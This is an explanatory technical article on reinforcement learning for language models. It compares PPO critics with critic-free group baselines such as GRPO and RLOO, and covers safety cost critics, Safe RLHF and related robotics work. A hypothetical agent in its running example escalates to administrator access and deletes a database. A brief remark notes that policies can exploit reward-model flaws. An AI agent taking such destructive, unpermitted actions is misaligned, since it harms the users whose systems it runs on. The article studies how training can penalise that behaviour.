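# Safety critics in language-model reinforcement learning, and what replaces them when the critic is removed

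## How reinforcement learning assigns credit, with and without a critic

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task and receives a score, and an update makes the actions behind good scores more probable and those behind bad scores less probable. Developers apply it to language models that have already learned from text, to make them more helpful, better at mathematics or able to carry out long tasks with tools. For some years the standard algorithm was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second network, the critic, alongside the language model. The critic predicts how much reward is still to come at any point in an attempt. A safety critic predicts harm instead. In February 2024 two papers, one on mathematics and one on human preferences, proposed training language models without a critic, by sampling several answers to the same prompt and comparing their scores. Many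 developers adopted this approach, which has no obvious place for a predictor of harm either.

What a training run loses without a critic depends on how the critic is used in the update. Suppose an agent has command-line access to a company's server, and a user asks it to free 20 gigabytes on a full disk without breaking the database. In one attempt, the agent lists the largest folders, reads a configuration file to find out which folders the database uses, deletes a folder of old logs and reports back. A script then checks the free space and queries the database. It returns 1 if both tests pass and 0 otherwise.

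The *policy* is the language model that chooses the agent's words and commands. It gives each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) a probability. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, map the other standard terms onto text. The *state* is the prompt plus everything written so far, and an *action* is the choice of the next token. For an agent, the state also includes whatever the tools have returned. A *trajectory* is one complete attempt, from the request to the final report, and each of its four commands or messages is a *step*. The *reward* is the script's 1 or 0. The *return* from a given point is the sum of all rewards from there to the end, so every step of a successful attempt has a return of 1 here. Textbook definitions of the return shrink each reward by a discount factor, γ, for every step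 of delay. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, set γ to 1 for language models because a generated text always ends.

Training moves the model's weights θ along

$$\hat g = \sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gave to action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The gradient term points in the direction that makes this action more probable, and the number $A_t$ sets how far to move and whether to move forwards or backwards. The crudest choice for $A_t$ is the reward of the whole trajectory. This is REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992. It is right on average and very noisy. With rewards of 0 and 1 it pushes up every action of every successful attempt, the useless ones included, and a failure produces no update at all.

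Subtracting a *baseline*, the expected result, helps with this. If the agent normally succeeds half the time, subtracting 0.5 turns the rewards 1 and 0 into +0.5 and −0.5, and failures start to count. The difference between the actual result and the expected one is the *advantage*. The subtraction does not distort the update on average, provided that the baseline b does not depend on the action, because the probabilities of all actions always sum to 1:

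$$\mathbb{E}_{a}\left[b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right] = b \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Designers can therefore take the baseline from almost any source, and PPO uses a different source than its successors do.

### The critic in PPO

A success rate of one half is a fair baseline at the start of the disk task, but it is too low once the agent has found out which folders the database uses, because success is then much more likely. In PPO, the critic provides a baseline that changes as the task proceeds. The critic is a network V that takes the current state as input and estimates the expected return from there on.

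A critic also makes it possible to rate a step before the final result is in. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, build on the one-step error

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

which takes the reward for the step plus the forecast after it, and subtracts the forecast before it. (In language-model training these formulas usually run over single tokens. Whole steps make for a shorter example.) Say the critic's forecasts in the successful attempt are 0.5 at the request, still 0.5 after the listing, 0.8 after the agent has opened the configuration file and 0.9 after the deletion. With γ = 1, and a reward of 1 at the end, where nothing is left to forecast, the four errors are 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. They add up to 0.5, the return minus the first forecast, and the largest share falls on opening the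 configuration file.

In another attempt the agent skips that file and deletes a folder that turns out to hold the database. If the forecast drops from 0.5 to 0.1 at the deletion, and the script returns 0 after the report, the three errors are 0, −0.4 and −0.1. Most of the blame lands on the deletion, although the only feedback in the whole attempt was a single 0 at the end. (A safety value head applies the same arithmetic to harm.)

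All of this is only as good as the forecasts. A critic that has not yet learned what the configuration file is worth would put a zero where the 0.3 stands. The remedy is to rely on real rewards for longer before falling back on a forecast. The sum $\delta_t + \gamma\delta_{t+1}$ contains two real rewards and the forecast two steps ahead, because the forecast in between cancels, and a sum of k errors contains k real rewards in the same way. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) averages all of these sums, with weights (1−λ), (1−λ)λ, (1−λ)λ² and so on, for some λ between 0 and 1. The average simplifies to

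$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l \, \delta_{t+l}.$$

At λ = 0, each step gets only its one-step error, so the steps of the successful attempt get 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 as before. At λ = 1, each step gets the return minus the forecast at that step: 0.5, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. At λ = 0.5, the values are roughly 0.19, 0.38, 0.15 and 0.1, so listing the folders gets part of the credit for what came after it.

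λ trades noise against bias. With λ = 1 the estimate is right on average however bad the critic is, but it carries the luck of everything that happened later in the trajectory, and this noise grows with the trajectory's length. With a low λ much of the noise disappears and the critic's mistakes enter the update. Schulman and colleagues regard bias as the more harmful of the two, since more data cures noise, whereas a biased estimate can settle on a poor solution even with unlimited data.

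PPO itself came two years later. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to use each batch of trajectories for several updates, which is risky, because the policy drifts away from the version that produced the batch. Write $\rho_t$ for the probability of an action under the current policy divided by its probability under that older version. PPO maximizes the average of

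$$\min\left(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\right),$$

so that an action gains nothing further once its probability has moved by more than a fraction ε in the direction that its advantage favours. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, ε = 0.2 gave an average of 0.82. Without clipping or any other brake the average was −0.39. The critic learns alongside the policy, by minimizing the squared difference between its forecasts and the returns estimated from the same trajectories.

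### Reward model, critic and reference policy

PPO on human preferences can require four models in memory at once: the policy and three others whose jobs are easy to confuse.

The *reward model* gives a finished response a single score for quality. Developers train it beforehand on pairs of responses that people have ranked, and usually freeze it. In the disk task, the script provides the score instead. The *critic* takes an unfinished trajectory and predicts the reward still to come. It has to keep learning throughout the run because the right prediction depends on how the current policy will continue. The *reference policy* is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, and a penalty grows as the trained policy moves away from it. Srivastava and Aggarwal explain that without this penalty, the policy can degenerate into gibberish that happens to exploit flaws in the reward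 model.

In the PPO reward that Shen and colleagues describe, every token carries a small penalty, $-\beta \log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy and β is a weight, and the last token also carries the reward model's score. The critic predicts the sum of these rewards. A cost model, like the reward model, scores a finished response, in its case for harm, so a training run can include a cost model and still have nothing that predicts harm.

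GRPO removes only the critic. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), in which DeepSeek introduced the method, keeps the reward model and the reference policy, but moves the penalty for drifting from the reference policy out of the reward and into the training objective. Some later recipes also drop the reward model and the reference policy, for separate reasons. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed rule that checks the final answer instead of a learned reward model. The rule stays accurate however far the policy drifts, which a learned reward model does not, so the paper's method leaves out the reference policy too.

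### Baselines from a group

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) and RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) get their baseline by repetition. The policy attempts the same request G times, which gives a *group* of trajectories with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$. GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}.$$

RLOO compares each trajectory with the mean of the others:

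$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j.$$

Liu and colleagues' variant, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), still subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, so $A_i = R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)$. If three of four attempts at the disk task succeed and the fourth deletes the database, the mean is 0.75, the standard deviation is about 0.43, and the advantages are as follows.

| Method | Each of the three successes | The failure |
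|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| RLOO | +0.33 | −1.00 |
| Mean only (Dr. GRPO) | +0.25 | −0.75 |

RLOO and the mean-only formula differ by a constant factor, G/(G−1), which is 4/3 here, because the group's mean includes the trajectory's own reward and is pulled slightly toward it. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) shows that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the mean-only update is on average (G−1)/G times the true gradient of the success rate. DeepSeekMath used groups of 64, for which the shortfall is under 2 per cent. A slightly higher learning rate makes up for it.

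GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. Changing the learning rate cannot compensate for this division, because the standard deviation differs from one prompt to the next. Liu and colleagues object to the division because it gives extra weight to prompts that the policy almost always or almost never solves. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) compares how three methods handle the standard deviation: GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO does not, and DAPO discards groups in which it is zero because all members received the same reward.

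It is less clear whether the objection matters much for ordinary accuracy. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports runs of a one-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Two Dr. GRPO runs ended at accuracies of 0.529 and 0.544, against 0.526 for a standard GRPO run. The gap is about as large as the difference between random seeds. However, the runs were short, and every variant was still changing when they stopped.

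GRPO's objective also divides each trajectory's contribution by its number of tokens. A failure of 2,000 tokens is therefore penalised a tenth as much per token as a failure of 200 tokens, and training comes to favour longer wrong answers over shorter ones. Dr. GRPO removes this division too, and in experiments by Liu and colleagues its wrong answers were substantially shorter. They found the same flaw in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, so it has little to do with removing the critic.

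Because there is no critic, each of these formulas yields one number per trajectory. In outcome-only training, where the only reward is for the final result, every token the policy wrote in that trajectory gets the same advantage. In the failed attempt, GRPO gives −1.73 to the harmless listing of the folders, the deletion and the report, whereas the critic in the example put 0.4 of the 0.5 points of blame on the deletion.

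Comparing attempts within the group partly corrects this. If all four attempts open with the same listing command, the three updates of +0.58 and the one of −1.73 on that command cancel out (leaving trajectory length aside), which is correct because the listing made no difference. The attempts then diverge, so the configuration file, the deletion and the report no longer occur in identical states across the group. Working out which of them mattered takes many more trajectories, whereas an accurate critic could do it within one. Shao and colleagues also describe a version of GRPO that rewards every reasoning step and sets a token's advantage to the sum of the normalized rewards from its own step onwards, but this requires a model that can score the steps.

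### Why developers dropped the critic

DeepSeekMath gives two reasons for removing the critic. First, the critic takes memory and computation because it is typically about the same size as the policy. Shen and colleagues estimate that it roughly doubles the burden. Second, the critic is hard to fit because it has to be accurate at every token, while usually only the last token receives a score. For example, the critic isn't given the 0.8 it should predict after the agent opens the configuration file. It has to learn that value from the final zeros and ones of many attempts, while the policy that produces those attempts keeps changing. A group's mean has no parameters to fit and is recalculated for each new group.

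Training with GRPO raised the score of DeepSeek's seven-billion-parameter model from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and from 82.9 to 88.2 per cent on GSM8K. The baseline was the same model before reinforcement learning, so these results show that training works without a critic, but not whether PPO would have done worse.

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues made that comparison in *Back to Basics* (2024). They applied RLOO, from a 2019 paper by Kool, van Hoof and Welling, to preference training. They went further than DeepSeek, arguing that a critic would be of little use there even if it required no extra resources. A critic mainly reduces noise. A language model that has already been through pretraining and fine-tuning puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens at each point, so there is less noise to reduce, and accepting the bias in a critic's forecasts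 brings little benefit. They tested this by varying λ in PPO on a dialogue dataset. The reward was highest at λ = 1, where the forecasts serve only as a baseline, and fell steadily as λ decreased to 0.

GPT-4 then judged the trained models' answers against reference answers. On a summarization task, RLOO with groups of four won 77.9 per cent of the comparisons and PPO won 67.6 per cent. On dialogue with a Llama model, the figures were 64.1 and 32.0 per cent. The dialogue result probably overstates RLOO's advantage. The PPO model's answers there averaged about 16 tokens, against about 60 for RLOO, which suggests that the PPO run had gone wrong.

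A more direct test of the critic in the same paper compared a method that used a learned baseline for every partial response with one that used only the running average of all past rewards. The running average did as well or slightly better each time. It scored 70.7 per cent against 70.4 on summarization, and 37.9 against 36.4 and 55.3 against 52.3 on dialogue with two different models. On these tasks the critic's token-by-token forecasts added no measurable benefit, and Ahmadian and colleagues conclude that one may as well treat the entire response as a single action. Dropping the critic does increase sampling time, since every prompt needs several responses, and the increase is larger for an agent whose attempts involve many tool calls than for a model writing a one-paragraph summary.

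Their argument also relies on two properties of single responses. The reward depends only on the complete text, and each new state is fully determined by the old text and the token the policy chose. For the agent on the server, however, a command's output comes from outside the policy, and one line of it can turn a promising attempt into a hopeless one. Some tasks also give rewards or penalties before the end, and Ahmadian and colleagues list intermediate rewards among the things they did not study.

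## What a learned safety value head does

The script in the disk task returns a reward of 0 both when the agent has deleted the database and when it has deleted nothing and the disk is still full, even though the first failure is far worse. Safe reinforcement learning therefore records harm in a separate number, the *cost*. In this task, the cost could be 1 at the step that destroys the database and 0 at every other step. Training then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost stays within a fixed limit. A task in this form is called a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP).

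A safety value head, or cost critic, forecasts cost in the way that PPO's critic forecasts reward. It can be a network of its own or an extra output on an existing critic. Its target is the cost value

$$V_C(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{l \ge 0} \gamma^l c_{t+l} \,\Big|\, s_t\Big],$$

where $c_t$ is the cost of step t and the average runs over the ways in which the current policy might continue. If the only possible cost is a single 1, and γ = 1, then $V_C$ is the probability that this policy will destroy the database from here. The cost advantage is the change in expected harm that an action brings about:

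$$A_C(s_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[c_t + \gamma V_C(s_{t+1})\right] - V_C(s_t).$$

GAE estimates the cost advantage from one-step errors, exactly as it does for reward. A positive cost advantage means the action is estimated to lead to more cost than expected, so the update makes that action less probable, the opposite of what a positive reward advantage does.

Cost models and guard models don't forecast. A guard model is a classifier that labels prompts or responses safe or unsafe, often in a deployed product. Suppose the agent has just given itself permission to delete anything on the server but has not yet deleted a file. The outputs of both models could correctly indicate that no harm has occurred, while $V_C$ could already be at 0.40.

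### A deleted database in five steps

Suppose the agent loses the database over five steps, and the cost critic's forecasts before each step are 0.01, 0.01, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.90. The agent incurs a cost of 1 at the last step. The table shows the blame for each step at three settings of GAE's λ, with γ = 1.

| Step | Forecast before it | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lists the largest folders | 0.01 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.99 |
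| 2. Switches to the administrator account | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| 3. Sorts the folders by size | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 4. Puts the database folder on a deletion list | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 5. Runs the deletion | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The critic localizes blame only when λ is below 1. At λ = 0, the blame falls on the two steps that made the disaster likely, the account switch and the deletion list. At λ = 1, the critic is only a baseline, and the harmless listing gets as much blame as the account switch.

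How far below depends on what counts as one time step. With λ = 0.95 and whole agent steps, the listing still gets 0.88 and the switch 0.93, so there is hardly any localization. If GAE runs over tokens and each step is 100 tokens long, an error shrinks to 0.6 per cent (0.95 to the power of 100) on the way back through one step. Information about the danger then reaches earlier steps almost entirely through the critic's forecasts.

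The deletion itself gets only 0.10 because the policy already had a 90% chance of deleting the folder by that point, so doing it was only slightly worse than expected. If the agent instead stops at the last moment, the fifth step gets −0.90, a large credit.

Now take an attempt that begins with the same two steps. This time the agent opens the configuration file at step 3, sees where the database is, and goes on to delete only old logs. The forecasts are 0.01, 0.01, 0.40, 0.02 and 0.01, and the total cost is 0. This is a *near miss*. At λ = 0 its errors are 0, 0.39, −0.38, −0.01 and −0.01. The switch of account gets the same 0.39 as in the disaster, and opening the file gets credit for removing the danger. At λ = 0.5 the switch still gets about 0.20. At λ = 1 it gets −0.01, a tiny reward for a dangerous move that happened to end well. (If both attempts freed the disk space, an outcome-only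 group comparison would give this one the same advantage as an attempt that never touched the administrator account.)

At λ = 0, near misses add to the blame for a risky action. Suppose the agent switches to the administrator account in 25 of 1,000 attempts, ten of those 25 end with a lost database, and the database is never lost without the switch. These counts match forecasts of 0.01 before the switch and 0.40 after it. At λ = 0, the switch gets a blame of 0.39 in all 25 attempts, for a total of 9.75. At λ = 1, it gets 0.99 in the ten disasters and −0.01 in the fifteen near misses, which also adds up to 9.75.

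An accurate critic therefore spreads the blame for a dangerous step evenly over disasters and near misses without increasing the total, which makes each batch a much better guide. A batch with only three such attempts has about a one-in-five chance of containing no disaster, and at λ = 1 that batch would slightly encourage the switch. But the critic must have learned the 0.40 from earlier disasters or other data, and how closely real critics approach such figures is an empirical question.

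### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) added a cost and a cost critic to PPO-based reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using Alpaca-7B, a small chat model.

Crowdworkers judged helpfulness and harm separately. They checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and labelled it safe or unsafe, then ranked pairs of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Annotators agreed in 69.0 per cent of cases on helpfulness and 66.5 per cent on safety, against 61.7 per cent when they had to give a single overall preference. The helpfulness rankings were used to train a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels were used to train a cost model, whose loss pushes the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. The labels are needed because a ranking alone has no natural zero against which to set a limit.

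In the reinforcement-learning stage every token has a cost of 0 except the last, which gets the cost model's score. A cost critic and GAE turn this single number into a cost advantage for each token, and a reward critic does the same for the reward. Each set of advantages goes into its own clipped PPO loss, and training minimizes

$$L = \frac{L_R - \mu L_C}{1 + \mu}.$$

Here μ is the Lagrange multiplier, an adjustable weight on harm. (Dai and colleagues write it as λ, but μ avoids confusion with the λ in GAE.) Apart from clipping, this amounts to ordinary PPO with the advantage $(A_R - \mu A_C)/(1+\mu)$ at each token. Suppose the switch to the administrator account has a cost advantage of 0.39 and, because it also makes the task easier, a reward advantage of 0.40. The two nearly cancel at μ = 1, but at μ = 4 the combined advantage is −0.23, so the policy learns to avoid the switch.

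Dividing by 1 + μ keeps the updates from growing when μ rises. It also explains why Dai and colleagues split the penalty for drifting from the reference policy, subtracting half from the reward and adding half to the cost. With this split, the penalty's weight after the division is β/2 for every value of μ. Their cost critic therefore predicts harm plus half of the drift penalty.

The multiplier changes during training according to

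$$\ln \mu_{k+1} = \ln \mu_k + \alpha\, \mu_k\, J_C,$$

where α is a learning rate and $J_C$ is a moving average of the cost model's scores plus a constant that sets the limit. If the average answer is too harmful, $J_C$ is positive and μ rises. The critic plays no part in this rule. The limit also applies to the average answer only. Dai and colleagues first state the goal as a limit on every response, then relax it to an average because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee the stricter version.

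This setup takes a lot of memory. The training script from PKU-Alignment, the Peking University team behind the method, uses separate models for the reward critic and the cost critic, and by default the cost critic starts as a copy of the cost model. Together with the reward model, cost model, policy and reference policy, that makes six models, while PPO on human preferences normally needs four.

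Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of data collection and training. Crowdworkers judged 53.08 per cent of the original model's answers on the evaluation set to be harmful, and 2.45 per cent of the final model's. When human evaluators compared the models' answers head to head, the final model's Elo score, a rating calculated from wins and losses, was 364 points higher for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. For comparison, the researchers replaced the adjustable multiplier with a fixed weight on cost and tried seven values from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one quality but worsened the other, and the best weights, 1 and 2, still did worse than the adjustable multiplier.

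The cost critic's contribution to this is hard to isolate because the second and third rounds also added new attack prompts and annotations, and no experiment removes only the critic. The hyperparameter tables give no value for GAE's λ, so it's unclear how sharply the critic localized blame. The method was also limited to single-turn conversations of a few hundred words, including both prompt and answer, whereas an agent's trajectory has many more places where blame could be misassigned.

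### A fixed penalty in place of the multiplier

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, kept the cost critic and removed the multiplier's updates. Their method, CS-RLHF, maximizes

$$J_R - \mu \max(J_C, 0),$$

where $J_R$ is the expected reward, $J_C$ is the expected cost minus a threshold, and μ stays at 20 throughout. In practice the program computes the average cost of each batch. If the average is above the threshold, the cost advantages enter the update at full weight. Otherwise they drop out. (The appendix prints the cost term with a sign that would increase harm if a programmer copied it literally. The gradient in the main text has the right one.)

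They object that the multiplier needs tuning, makes training unstable and guarantees safety only on average over the iterations. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for a library of safe-reinforcement-learning algorithms, similarly warns that a multiplier that starts too high or learns too fast can leave the agent with little reward, and that the opposite settings can let it break the constraint.

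For the fixed penalty, Pandit and colleagues prove that the best policy exceeds the threshold by at most ε if μ is at least $R_{\max}/\epsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ bounds the size of the reward. The proof assumes, without saying so, that the best safe policy has a non-negative expected reward. If rewards can be anywhere between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, μ must be at least twice as large. The guarantee also applies only to the ideal solution of the objective, which PPO may not find, and it still limits only the expected cost. The method still requires tuning. At μ = 30, every answer in their test was in the safe region, but many had become unhelpful.

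Another drawback of the on-off rule is that one catastrophic answer in a large batch of harmless ones may leave the average below the threshold and so have no effect on the update. Safe RLHF's multiplier may become small in the same situation, but it never reaches zero.

CS-RLHF also has a new cost model, a classifier trained on about 2,500 answers, each labeled safe or unsafe. Pandit and colleagues argue that pairwise rankings can give a safe answer a cost above zero merely because other answers are safer, and they construct an example with only five answers. Dai and colleagues had tried using a safety classifier's scores as costs and found that harmlessness improved much less than with their own cost model. The two results conflict, perhaps because the developers of the newer classifier chose training examples that separate dangerous content from merely alarming words.

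To measure the two changes separately, Pandit and colleagues trained four policies and tested them on JailbreakBench, a set of 200 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. Human evaluators and the guard model WildGuard judged the answers.

| Cost model | Weight on cost | Safe (human) | Safe and helpful (human) | Safe (WildGuard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
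| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 67.5% | 62.5% | 63.5% |
| CS-RLHF | Multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| CS-RLHF | Fixed penalty | 91.5% | 85.5% | 93.5% |

Each change helps, and the two together help more than the sum of their separate effects. All four policies use separate cost advantages, so the experiment provides little evidence about what the critic contributes.

### Four functions of a cost critic

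A cost critic can serve as a *baseline* for cost, a job that a group's mean can also do.

*Localizing blame* depends more on accurate forecasts, because it needs a λ below 1. With that setting, if the critic predicts no added risk from the administrator account, the blame for the deleted database will fall on later steps every time.

The critic can also apply what it learned about danger on one prompt to another, because its weights persist after the batch that contained a disaster. If the agent loses a database on one server, the critic may also predict more harm from a similar command on another server, even though the user there has asked for something else. A group mean can't transfer this information because it includes only the attempts at one prompt. The transfer matters most when harm is rare, since nearly all batches then contain no disaster to learn from.

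Finally, $V_C$ gives a *danger reading at run time*. It is available before the harm occurs, so a system could pause the agent at 0.40 and ask a person for permission. This use requires the absolute level to be right, which matters less for training. If a critic's forecasts were all too high by 0.2, the error would cancel between successive forecasts and affect only the last step, so the critic would localize blame almost as well as before. But an alarm set to go off at 0.2 would sound as soon as the user had typed the request. The reading also has to match the policy in use, and it becomes stale if developers keep training the policy without the critic.

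Neither of the two language-model methods uses its cost critic at run time. Pandit and colleagues add a safety check after training that uses the cost model instead. The policy writes ten answers, and the system picks the one with the best combination of reward and cost. With this check, CS-RLHF gave safe answers to 76 of 80 prompts, and Safe RLHF to 49. The check suits a chatbot, because its unused answers do no harm. It doesn't suit an agent that must act on a live server to compare outcomes, because actions such as deleting folders can do harm before the system chooses among them.

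### Safety critics in robotics

Robotics researchers were using safety critics well before Safe RLHF, partly because a robot can break things while it is still learning. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained a critic to give cautious estimates of how safe a state is. They used it to limit the probability of catastrophic failure at every iteration of training, and they proved an upper bound on that probability. They also analyzed the trade-off between safety and how fast the policy improves.

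*Recovery RL* (2020) uses the danger estimate to decide which of two policies controls a robot while it is moving. The system first learns from existing data which situations tend to end in a violation, so the robot doesn't have to cause every accident itself before it can predict one. It then trains a task policy that pursues only the reward and a recovery policy that takes over whenever a violation becomes likely. In six simulated domains, the method balanced task successes against violations 2 to 20 times more efficiently than earlier methods that pursued both goals with one policy. On a physical robot, it was about 3 times more efficient.

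More recent work applies these ideas to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. SafeVLA (2025), which shares three authors with Safe RLHF, treats training these models as a CMDP. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), each safety constraint has its own budget and a cost can arise at any step. That gives a critic much more to learn from than a single score on the last token. The survey also describes SORL, a more general method with a critic that estimates the probability of future failure, giving less weight to later failures, and steers the policy towards safer exploration and recovery.

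*ShieldVLA* (2026) argues that SafeVLA's multiplier oscillates and that its constraint is soft because it limits only the expected total cost. It instead uses a safety critic based on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a control-theory method for finding the safe set, which contains the states from which an agent can still avoid failure. Being in the safe set is different from how well the current policy will probably do. For example, after the switch to the administrator account, $V_C$ is 0.40, but the server is still in the safe set because the agent could switch back. The critic's output determines when the training objective focuses on safety and when it focuses on reward. A vision-language model sets the cost of each step by scoring what the camera shows.

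*SafeDojo* (2026) instead gets its forecasts from a video world model, which predicts what the camera will see after a given action. The model generates imagined futures, and the system estimates the risk of collision from the model's internal representations. This lets the robot learn from imagined accidents. For an agent on a server, the equivalent would be a model that predicts the output of commands before the agent runs them.

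### How common cost critics were in language-model training

Language-model developers probably never used separate cost critics widely, so GRPO can't have displaced many of them. Dai and colleagues describe their work as the first to combine safe reinforcement learning with RLHF, and the open-source catalogue Ecosyste.ms describes their software library as the first framework to consider safety preferences during the RLHF stage. These are the developers' own claims, but the design of an ordinary language-model training library also supports them. The trainer documented in OpenDILab's *ppo trainer* takes one critic and one reward model. It isn't known whether companies have used cost critics in unpublished training runs.

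The usual approach was to combine helpfulness and safety into one reward, R − νC, with a weight ν that developers set by hand. Dai and colleagues cite Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, as an example. A single critic then forecasts the combined reward. If the weight is fixed and the forecasts are accurate, the policy update is no worse for it, because expectations add up:

$$V_{R-\nu C} = V_R - \nu V_C, \qquad A_{R-\nu C} = A_R - \nu A_C.$$

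The single critic can therefore provide a baseline for the combined reward, identify which parts of a response lowered it, and generalize to other prompts. Separate critics become useful when the weight changes during training, as it does with a multiplier, because each change makes the combined forecast out of date. They may also be easier to fit when harm is rare and the combined forecast mostly reflects task success.

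The combined critic's forecast cannot show danger separately from reward. With ν = 1, switching to the administrator account raises expected reward by 0.40 and expected cost by 0.39, so the combined forecast changes by only 0.01. A developer who moves from this kind of PPO to GRPO loses a critic that had learned something about harm, but whose output could not have been used to detect it.

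## What group baselines do with a rare harmful action

A developer who replaces the critic with a group baseline can still train against harm by adding a penalty for it to the reward. The claim that removing the critic removes the safety signal is therefore too broad. It combines several complaints: a group seldom includes a rare disaster, the group formula discards the disaster's severity, the wrong steps are penalized, and near misses are treated as clean attempts. Some of these apply to GRPO but not to RLOO, and the one about rarity also applies to PPO.

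### How often a group contains a disaster

Suppose the agent on the server destroys the database in 1 of 1,000 attempts. The chance that a group of eight contains at least one such attempt is $1 - 0.999^8$, or about 0.8 per cent. In the other 99.2 per cent of groups every attempt has a cost of 0, so comparing costs yields nothing. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, give the general formula. If the policy responds safely to a prompt with probability p, a group of G responses contains both safe and unsafe ones with probability

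$$P_{\text{mix}} = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

Larger groups help because the chance of including a disaster grows roughly in proportion to group size. A group of 64 would contain a disaster 6.2 per cent of the time, but would require eight times as many samples as a group of 8.

PPO has the same problem, because eight attempts at eight different prompts contain a disaster as often as eight attempts at one prompt if the harm rate is the same. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 240 batches of 128 attempts each. At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, a run of that size would contain about 31 disasters, with or without a critic. In batches without a disaster, a trained cost critic can still penalize risky steps, but a group comparison cannot.

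Chen and colleagues treat the missing contrast at p close to 1 as saturation, meaning the model has little left to learn about the prompt. That is reasonable for a chatbot that sometimes gives a mildly improper answer. It is less reasonable for an agent that cleans 10,000 disks a day, which at p = 0.999 would still lose an average of ten databases a day.

### What happens to the size of the penalty

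Now take a group that does contain a disaster, and leave task reward aside for the moment. One attempt gets −C and the other seven get 0. The mean is −C/8 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{7}\,C/8$, so GRPO's advantages are

$$A_{\text{harm}} = -\sqrt{7} \approx -2.65, \qquad A_{\text{clean}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{7}} \approx +0.38.$$

In a group of eight responses with one violation, GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the penalty C, so penalties of 1 and 1,000 produce the same update. RLOO gives −C to the violator and +C/7 to each of the others, so its update scales with the penalty. The two methods give the same advantages only when C is √7, or about 2.65.

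GRPO thus penalizes a rare violation, but the penalty is 2.65 whatever the harm, which is high for a badly formatted report and low for a lost database. The penalty also depends on the group size. For a single violator it is $\sqrt{G-1}$, or 7.9 in a group of 64, and *Cord* (2026), a paper on diffusion language models, derives the same square-root growth. A developer who enlarges the groups to reduce noise therefore unintentionally changes how heavily harm is penalized.

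In *Beyond Variance*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave wrong answers a reward of $-\lambda_{\text{neg}}$ instead of 0, but their derivation shows that $\lambda_{\text{neg}}$ cancels except for tiny numerical effects. Losing the information about severity does no harm in mathematics, where one wrong answer is as bad as another. The fixed penalty suits their purpose, because they wanted rare failures on easy problems to count heavily. They paired one easy problem on which failures are rare with a hard one on which successes are rare. Training on this pair raised the share of AIME 2025 competition problems that the model solved at least once in eight tries to 22.2 per cent, against 16.8 for two problems chosen by the usual heuristic.

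The advantages also depend on the task reward. Suppose that, of eight attempts, four free the disk space (reward 1), three fail harmlessly (reward 0), and one frees the space but destroys the database (reward 1 − C). GRPO's advantages for three values of the penalty C are as follows.

| Penalty C | Clean success | Harmless failure | Success with harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.90 | −0.54 | −1.98 |
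| 10 | +0.51 | +0.20 | −2.62 |
| 100 | +0.39 | +0.36 | −2.65 |

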